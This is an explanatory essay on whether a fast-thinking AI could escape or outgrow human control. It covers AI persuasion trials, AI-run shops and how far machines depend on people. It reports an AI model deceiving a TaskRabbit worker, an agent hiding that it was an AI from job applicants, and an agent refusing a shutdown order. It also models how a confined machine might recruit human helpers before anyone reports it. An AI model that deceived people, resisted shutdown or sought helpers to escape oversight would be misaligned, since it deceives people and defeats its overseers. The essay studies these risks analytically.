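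Even a small advantage in forecasting can earn money. The newspaper reports that the company FutureSearch had earned 6 per cent since June on $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market. It also reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That is nearly sixteen doublings, which takes great luck as well as skill, so FutureSearch's return is probably a better guide to what good forecasts are worth.

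### Experiments on machines

Kelly thought that inventing a better kind of mind also takes data, trial and error, not just thinking. This matters for Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. The experiments this requires run on computers, which are much faster than cells, but chips are limited, and testing an idea on a large model can occupy thousands of them for weeks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers argued over whether this would cap how much AI can speed up AI research.

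Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another. Let R be the pace of research, K the computing power available for experiments and L the amount of thinking, each set to 1 at today's level. Then

R = ((1 − p)K^ρ + pL^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where p is the weight of thinking and ρ measures how easily the two inputs replace each other. At ρ = −1, with K unchanged, this is Amdahl's law again. For any negative ρ, more thinking alone can't push R above (1 − p)^(1/ρ). With p = 0.5, that ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. At zero or above there is no ceiling at all, so small differences in ρ have enormous consequences.

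Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that the ceiling is probably high. A large supply of excellent researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising experiments early and find ways to run each one with less computing. Their discoveries would also let the existing chips run more experiments. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, as they have recently, the same chips can run three times as many such experiments a year later.

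The best evidence for a low limit on what extra thinking can achieve is that small experiments can mislead. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the improvements to AI algorithms made between 2012 and 2023. On small models, these explained only a tiny part of the estimated gain in efficiency. Most of the gain they could account for came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with scale. Researchers with only small computers might have underrated it. If the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only in large runs, extra thinking can't fully make up for a shortage of chips.

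In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine whether thinking and computing power can replace each other, using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. The two could readily replace each other in one version of their model, but not in a version that allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Four companies over ten years provide little data, and none of it comes from a time when a company had more artificial researchers than human ones.

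Genewein and colleagues also leave the question open. They point out that if AI speeds up the research that improves AI, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No finite system can do that, and they note that frictions normally turn such growth into an S-shaped curve long before then. But nobody knows where this curve would level off, and its early part would look much the same whether that was just above human ability or far beyond it.

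If a machine could improve itself only a little with the chips it has, it would need many more to improve quickly. People own the chips and the factories that make them, and a new factory takes years to build.

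## What a machine can get people to believe and do by talking to them

A machine that needed more chips but could communicate only by text would have to persuade the chips' owners to provide them, and people read slowly.

### How fast people take in words

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour of almost any kind runs at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. For example, a very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

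Slow fingers don't explain the figure, because people are also slow at taking information in. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who studied one for 5.5 seconds took in 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. By a similar calculation, people take in about 13 bits per second when listening to a talk at a comfortable pace, and between 28 and 45 when reading.

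The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate far higher. But Sauerbrei found the argument almost airtight for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter in a conversation. The rate for speech also depends on whether one counts sounds or words. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison...* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits per second for sounds and 13 for words.

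Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that all these measurements come from outward behaviour, so people may think faster than the measurements show. A message sent at a low bit rate can also matter a great deal, as in Lawrence's example of the hot drink, and Vinge's prisoner might need only a single "yes" from its masters.

If a machine thought a million times as fast as the person reading its messages, it would have about 114 years to think during each hour of the reader's time. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 15,000 words in an hour, or about fifty pages. The machine could spend nearly three days choosing each word, but it couldn't make the reader take in more of them. It would also learn about the reader slowly. People type about 51 words a minute on average, so an hour of nonstop typing would give the machine only about 3,000 words to study.

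Leading models already write about 20 words a second, nearly five times as fast as this reader reads, so a faster model would only finish its reply sooner. Extra speed is therefore useful for preparing what to say.

To reach many people at once, a machine has to produce a lot of text quickly. In recent experiments, the machine wrote roughly 1,800 words in a persuasive conversation. Ten million such conversations would require 18 billion words, which would take one copy of a leading model more than 28 years to write. Ten thousand copies could write them in about a day, if ten million people agreed to talk.

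### Machines against paid persuaders

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing, and rate it again. A control group chats about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings, in points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. One version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by nearly 12 points in conversations of about nine minutes. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

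Machines have also changed voters' preferences during real campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris model moved about 4 points towards Harris, while opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10 points. Americans had probably heard most of the arguments already. These shifts were larger than video adverts usually produce, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and it isn't clear that the results would carry over to ordinary political life.

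In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as people.

Salvi's human debaters were ordinary members of the public. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger persuaders, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Across four experiments with 6,923 people,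 the AI models were more persuasive than every group.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI slowed to human writing speed | about 10 |
| AI at full speed | 13 to 14 |

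The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, or 34 words a minute. The AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it wait about as long and write about as little as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, as the row for the slowed AI shows.

So writing speed helped only because people type much more slowly than they read. A machine can write as fast as people read, and the models in the trial already did, since their readers hardly waited for a reply. A model that wrote a thousand times faster would gain almost nothing from the extra speed.

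The trials provide much less evidence about preparation, which a fast mind would have plenty of time for. Debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by about one point, which may have been chance. But a person can bring only so much research to a live chat, and nobody gave a machine the equivalent of years to prepare for one listener. Even then, the machine would need to understand that listener well, and current models still miss some of what people leave unsaid.

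The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

### Facts, true and false

The models' main advantage was a large supply of facts, or at least statements that sounded like facts. In the 2025 study, telling a model to focus on information made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. In the 2026 trial, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The number of claims predicted very well how much each kind of persuader, human or machine, influenced people.

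Personal details mattered less than Salvi's result suggests. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried several ways of tailoring arguments to the listener and found that they added an average of less than half a point. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that pattern continued, a millionfold increase would add less than 10 points, although nobody has tested models anywhere near that size.

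Training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably about the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. Extra training in persuasion raised a model with only 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger one. If small models can be this persuasive, the owner of the largest model has less of an advantage, but more people can afford a persuasive machine.

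The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 study and the one with voters, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truths. A more likely explanation is that a model that has to produce a great many claims runs out of good ones. Accuracy can also differ between the two sides of a debate, and according to the commentary that Nature Asia quotes, this can happen even when models are instructed to stay truthful.

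In the 2026 trial, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A machine with subjective years to prepare might not need false claims, since it could search for true ones that favoured its case. Fact-checkers would then have nothing to correct, but the listener could still come away with a one-sided view.

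### Getting people to act

People can agree with a statement without acting on it, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which meant giving a name and email address to a campaign group. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first experiment, people who had this conversation also gave the group an average of 8 pence more than those who had chatted about something neutral.

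There was no sign that the conversations which changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. Facts changed opinions without producing extra signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signing increased mainly among those who had. It seems easier to get a sympathiser to act than to change an opponent's mind and get them to act.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus, then had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the fundraisers about 7 pence more. That is a large difference in skill, but less than a pound was still at stake for each person, and nobody in any of these trials had to risk a job or break a rule.

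The effects also faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a new donation was undetectable after four and a half months. This is a serious weakness for a machine that needs lasting support, although it could perhaps compensate by talking to the same people again. It matters much less if the machine needs somebody to do something once, since a charity, for example, keeps a donation even after the donor loses interest.

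### Whether people are easy to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. If listening had usually harmed people, they would have stopped listening, and human communication could not have evolved. Mercier therefore expects people to have ways of protecting themselves. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, weigh the reasons, and consider how competent the speaker is and whether the speaker has something to gain. When they can't tell whether to believe a claim, they mostly keep the view they had.

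Research on propaganda and political advertising gives Mercier considerable support. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate was that adverts and canvassing had no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Nazi radio propaganda seems to have increased antisemitism where it was already common and backfired where it wasn't.

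Mercier also holds that people often profess strange beliefs without acting on them. After a rumour spread in 2016 that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child abuse ring, many Americans told pollsters they believed it. One man went there with a rifle, while some of the other believers left the restaurant bad reviews.

The AI trials fit this account better than one might expect. People changed their views when they heard reasons, and changed them less in an American election in which most voters had already made up their minds. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand found that discussing a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo reduced believers' confidence in it by about a fifth, and the change lasted at least two months. But a later study by Costello and colleagues found that an AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories.

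Participants couldn't tell the false claims from the true ones, which fits Mercier's account badly. Mercier could answer that they had no time to look anything up and little reason to, since a mistaken opinion about British policy wouldn't affect them. An engineer deciding whether to give a machine access to the internet has much more reason to be careful. Yet weighing reasons protects people only if they can judge the reasons, and the engineer may be unable to follow an argument that the machine had the equivalent of a century to prepare. The safest response is then to refuse to be persuaded, as Mercier says people usually do. That would keep the machine contained, but the engineer would also be unable to use its best advice.

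### Advisers and companions

People also judge a speaker by experience, so they are likely to trust a machine that has given them good advice for two years more than a stranger in a 14-minute chat. Many people are now building up that kind of history with a machine. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 68 per cent had asked AI for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* adds that the advice was about a worry or a decision, and that the percentages are medians across countries. Among those who used AI every day, half had used it as a companion.

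These figures are rough because Gallup did not select participants at random in 14 of the countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026). Young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier, but we can't tell from the survey whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. Most of them were not devoted to it. In most countries, they rated the relationship "medium" more often than any other rating.

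Adults also ask AI for advice on important decisions. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* that 67 per cent of American adults who used AI companions had consulted them about health and lifestyle, 41 per cent about money and 11 per cent about how to vote.

People can ask AI for advice without trusting it. In a 2025 survey described in CBS News' *More teens say they're using AI for friendship*, half of American teenagers said they distrusted AI's advice, although a third had discussed something serious with AI instead of a person. Surveys like these show how many people a machine could influence through an existing relationship, but not how much it could influence them. A direct test would compare how people respond to the same advice from an assistant they have used for a year and from one they have just started using.

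There is some evidence that people become attached enough to chatbots to affect what they do. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 ChatGPT users for four weeks in a 2025 trial and found that those who trusted it more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Complaining online takes little effort, but these users did it without prompting from GPT-4o, and their complaints changed a decision its creators had made about it.

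### How many helpers a machine needs

How much persuasion the speed argument requires depends on what the machine must achieve. It would need millions of people to cooperate for years to govern a country, and an effect that shrinks from 13 points to 2 within months falls far short of that. Such an effect might still tip a close election, as Lazar's point about voters suggests. The machine may need to persuade only one person to help it escape confinement.

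The trials measure average effects, so they are a poor guide to whether a machine could find that one helper. Suppose one person in 10,000 would do something drastic after an hour's conversation with a machine. A study with 6,923 participants would have an even chance of including no such person, and even if one took part, a request for a donation would be unlikely to reveal it. A machine that needs one helper would gain more from someone like the man who took a rifle to the pizzeria than from all the believers who stayed at home.

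Talk alone can get some people to do things that harm them greatly. Americans reported losing more than a billion dollars to romance scams in 2023, often to people they had never met. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a series of text conversations with people who had said that nothing could persuade them to let it out. He won three of the five games. He has kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't check why the players gave in, and agreeing to release an AI in a game is much easier than releasing a real one.

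The closest real case is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's language model LaMDA and judging it sceptically. In 2022 he became convinced that it was sentient, introduced it to a lawyer and published his conversations with it. Google fired him. LaMDA was weak by today's standards, and there is no good reason to think it was pursuing a plan.

A search for helpers carries a risk that none of the persuasion trials measured, which is that somebody raises the alarm. Suppose a machine approaches people one at a time, and each independently agrees to help with probability p, reports the approach with probability r, or does neither. If it can keep going, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

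p/(p + r).

If one person in a thousand would help and one in a hundred would report it, the machine succeeds about 9 per cent of the time, however many people it can reach. Contacting people faster gets it through the list sooner but doesn't improve the odds. Better judgement about whom to ask would improve them, and so would a request that seemed too harmless to report, like the helpful advice in Vinge's example. Preparation could help with both, so a fast mind would have its greatest advantage here. The masters can reduce that advantage by making it easy to report requests and by requiring several people to approve anything important. If three people each have a one in a hundred chance of agreeing and decide independently, the chance that all three agree is one in a million.

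Also, people who help a machine can give it only what they control. Lemoine could find LaMDA a lawyer, but Google owned the computers it ran on.

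## Whether a machine that depends on people can outgrow them

People supply everything an AI system runs on. A sceptic can therefore accept that a machine would think fast and talk persuasively, and still doubt that it would become more powerful than its creators, because they could stop supplying it.

| What the machine needs | Who supplies it | How soon it would suffer without it |
|---|---|---|
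| Electricity | Grid operators and data centre staff | Within minutes on batteries, or a day or two on diesel generators |
| Repair | Technicians | Gradually, over months or years |
| New chips | A few companies and their thousands of suppliers | Not at first, but it couldn't grow |
| Money | Owners, customers and investors | When the next bills fall due |
| Legal standing | Legislatures and courts | Whenever it has to own, sign or sue |
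| Permission to act | Its developer, and users who connect their accounts | At once |

A data centre without technicians might decline slowly, unless its cooling broke down first. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours, and 148 of these interruptions came from faulty chips. At that rate about 6 per cent of the chips would fail in a year. Chips are the hardest item to replace, because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts.

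The lack of legal standing may be easier to get around. An AI system can't own property in its own name, but the American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that one could control a company with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this, but a machine wouldn't need such a company if a person were willing to sign documents on its behalf.

### Depending on someone without being weaker

Kings depended on farmers for food but still ruled them. A king would soon send soldiers against a farmer who withheld his harvest, and could eat other farmers' grain in the meantime.

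Being needed gives suppliers power only if the other side can't soon replace what they withhold, and usually only if they act together. According to Roman tradition, the common people walked out of Rome in 494 BC, and the nobles, who needed them as soldiers, let them have officials of their own. But when about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981, the government kept much of the traffic moving with supervisors, military staff and controllers who had stayed at work. President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of the strikers.

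Suppose a machine can get what it needs from any of n suppliers, and each refuses with probability q, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them refuse is qⁿ. If q is 0.9, a machine with one possible supplier fails to get what it needs 90 per cent of the time. With ten suppliers the figure is 35 per cent, and with fifty it is 0.5 per cent. A law that binds every supplier can change this, because their refusals are no longer independent. A machine also needs electricity, chips and permission all at once, so people trying to restrain it can concentrate on whichever has the fewest suppliers.

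Thinking speed matters little against people who control the machine's power supply. If somebody takes ten seconds to cut the power, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed has the equivalent of about 28 hours to think, but thinking can't replace the lost electricity. To keep running, it would need to have already arranged another supply or a copy of itself elsewhere.

### Shops that models run

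Researchers have begun to test how well a model can get what it needs through people. In early 2025, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and messaged customers on Slack. When it needed physical work done, it emailed Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves.

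Claudius was good at finding suppliers but lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into so many discounts that it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Unlike Vinge's prisoner, which talks its captors into helping it, Claudius let ordinary office workers talk it out of money.

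Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

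Claudius still had poor judgement about people. It offered a member of staff $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to guard the fridge. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the company's chief executive. The people running the project then retook control. Anthropic suspects that many such mistakes come from training models to be helpful. If so, developers could probably make an agent much harder to exploit by training it differently.

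In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a larger business to run, with $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market. The lease costs $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired two people. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people signed the lease and helped with permits, and that the staff legally work for Andon Labs. In the shop's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day and turned to "the Board" when it got stuck.

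The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) shows how much Luna relied on help from people. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront.

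Luna had forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the $100,000 was down to $60,000 by September. At that rate, the rest would last less than eight months. A clerk there sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna therefore has the title of manager but little of the usual power over staff.

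Yet the shop couldn't trade without Luna either. When two doctors who study digital psychiatry tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the clerk to take their money. Luna was a bad manager, but people had made the shop depend on it by setting up no other way to make a sale.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The staff put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. But the café passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

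The same article describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* gave orders to an agent called Vendo. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control to a person. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, wondered whether this showed an instinct for self-preservation. The refusal seems weak evidence for that, because the journalists had been trying to trick Vendo, in one case with a forged letter, and an agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be no use to its owner.

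Models have quickly become better at running simulated businesses. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, every model failed Andon Labs' simulated vending business in late 2024, but by May 2025 one had beaten the human benchmark. In September 2026 the company launched Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses to agents. Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI could already run a vending business and might need two more years to run something like Walmart. The two-year estimate looks optimistic given Andon Market's accounts.

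### Hired hands and borrowed accounts

A machine without a body can pay people to act for it. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, but the worker was real. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

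By 2026 agents could do more of this by themselves. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and offered some applicants work after a single phone call of 5 to 15 minutes. The Next Web reports that Luna didn't always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it predicted that doing so would put off good candidates. In February 2026 RentAHuman opened, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands in the physical world. When Reece Rogers of *Wired* signed up, the work on offer was mostly publicity for AI start-ups, so most of the demand probably came from people rather than agents.

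An agent can also use other people's accounts. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots, and on 2 December it opened them to $20-a-month subscribers. *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) explains that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any accounts the user connects. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

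These users supply money, legal standing and permission, three of the things in the table. Any of them can disconnect an agent in a minute, but only if they notice a reason to. Suppose 10 million agents each handled $100 of spending a month and steered 1 per cent of it towards a particular seller. Each user would fail to notice a dollar of redirected spending, and the seller would gain $10 million a month in sales. At present, the company that runs the agents would be most likely to benefit, since it controls how they behave.

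An experiment at Anthropic suggests that users might well not notice differences in how well AI agents perform. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that in April 2026 agents bargained on behalf of 69 employees and made 186 deals for real goods worth about $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and found a clear difference in how well agents performed, but the participants couldn't detect it.

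### Replacing human hands

People would lose much of their power over a machine if robots could mine its metals, build its power stations and make its chips. Robots are far from being able to do this. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.66 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, or about one for every 770 workers in the world, and most of them repeat a few movements in a fixed place. The research firm Omdia estimates that makers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In one of the best-known trials, robots from the company Figure loaded metal parts for welding in a BMW factory for eleven months.

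AI models can make robots easier to use. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment in which two teams of Anthropic employees with no expertise in robotics tried to get a robot dog to do various tasks. The team with Claude's help did more tasks, and did them faster, than the team with only the internet. But Claude was helping people use a robot that a factory had already built.

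Some factories come close to running alone. At the Japanese company Fanuc, robots build other robots, sometimes for weeks without supervision, but people still bring in the parts and materials. To be self-sufficient, a machine would need to automate its whole supply chain back to the mines, including production of the 100,000 parts in an ASML chipmaking machine.

Nobody has built such an industry, so estimates of how fast it could grow are based on design studies. In 1980 a NASA study proposed a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would copy itself in a year. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated that fully automated factories on Earth using today's methods would also take about a year to double, and they expected growth to speed up later. If output of humanoid robots doubled every year from 13,000, it would pass 100 million a year after 13 years. People could shorten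 this time greatly by converting car factories, but shortages of materials or skilled robots could lengthen it.

Davidson and Hadshar expect human workers, directed by AI, to do much of the building at first. A machine would therefore have to depend on people even more for some years before it could stop depending on them, and people would have plenty of time to refuse to help.

### Giving power away

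*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their own societies even if no machine ever outwits them or tries to seize power. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems have to keep people reasonably well off because they can't run without human work.

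In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money goes to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. Boycotts and strikes also lose force when the people taking part have little to spend and employers don't need their work.

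States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a major reason why rulers extended education and political rights. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used machines for its administration and army would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Countries that depend on oil revenue provide a partial test. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can last after some of the pressures that produced them are gone.

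Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people grow wealthier while their share of influence shrinks, from one in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. The milder one might be hard to resist. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers would be doing well while they still had the power to object.

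This route needs AI that is useful enough for people to prefer it to human workers, and competition in which those who don't use it fall behind. A machine that worked at a human pace for a tenth of the wages would be enough; it wouldn't have to think thousands of times faster than people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, and as something that systems of varying competence could bring about together. If one company lets AI make its decisions and grows by 12 per cent a year, while a more careful rival of the same initial size grows by 8, it will be about twice its rival's size after 20 years. Speed matters because it helps make a machine useful, and because the faster a machine works, the more is lost by stopping to check it carefully.

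MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, describes two investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other does whatever the AI recommends. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make many more trades a day. The essay concludes that a dangerous system wouldn't have to break into anything important. The most powerful system would probably also be the most useful, so people would already have connected it to the economy and to infrastructure.

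According to the essay, people could physically disconnect the machine, but nobody should expect them to. A hospital that saves twice as many patients with AI can't go back to its old methods without letting people die whom it could have saved. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered turning off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute, but dropped the idea because of the likely cost and danger. Shutting down a dangerous AI would require much greater sacrifices from countries that don't trust one another, while experts were still arguing about the threat.

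The Edison story is rather weak evidence, because leaving the lights on put nobody in danger. On 11 September 2001 American officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land, and about 4,500 landed within three hours. A single agency had authority over all of them, and nobody doubted the threat. The essay is more convincing about a danger that grows slowly and crosses borders, where no single agency would have authority and some people would doubt the threat.

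In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out people's ability to fight back. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, so their society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their savings. Fear of advanced AI could therefore lead to major political conflict before the technology arrives.

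Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but think that pressure from each part of society would undermine resistance in the others. Yet in 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. They had leverage because the studios still needed them. This supports Jedlička's view that people won't simply accept decline, but also suggests they need to act while others still depend on their work.

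In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* slowing development by law, partly by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

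### When a machine's gain is nobody's loss

Even if machines gain great power, people don't necessarily lose theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales points out that arguments that machines will take over often switch between two senses of power. When one party gains illegitimate "power over" another, the other loses power by definition. But machines are supposed to seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and that is "power to", the ability to get things done, which one party can gain without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, while the patients gain years of life.

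Bales accepts that a machine's gains could still harm people. Machines might control people against their interests, take away what they need to live well, or leave them with no say in the future of civilisation. The third harm could occur even if people flourished. For example, they might live well on Earth while machines settled the rest of the galaxy, but have no influence over most of what happened.

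On this account, a machine's dependence on people can harm them as well as help them. A machine that needs human labour, or that people could switch off, has a reason to control them. A machine that doesn't need people and can't be switched off by them has much less reason to, although it might still take their land and energy. Bales therefore suggests that machines may seek control over people mainly within a middle range of ability, where they are able to gain control but still need people or could be switched off by them.

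Within that range, trade might serve a machine better than force. People would fight back against force, probably with their own AI systems, but they already work willingly for wages. Bales thinks the most extreme losses would require machines with goals that no amount of resources would satisfy, and finds the existing arguments for expecting such machines speculative.

The speed argument's conclusion could come true without anyone becoming worse off, because it is only a comparison between machines and their creators. If people could do twice as much as they can now and machines a hundred times as much, the machines would be more powerful than people, but people would still be more powerful than ever. How much say people had would then depend on what the machines still needed from them and whether people were willing to withhold it.
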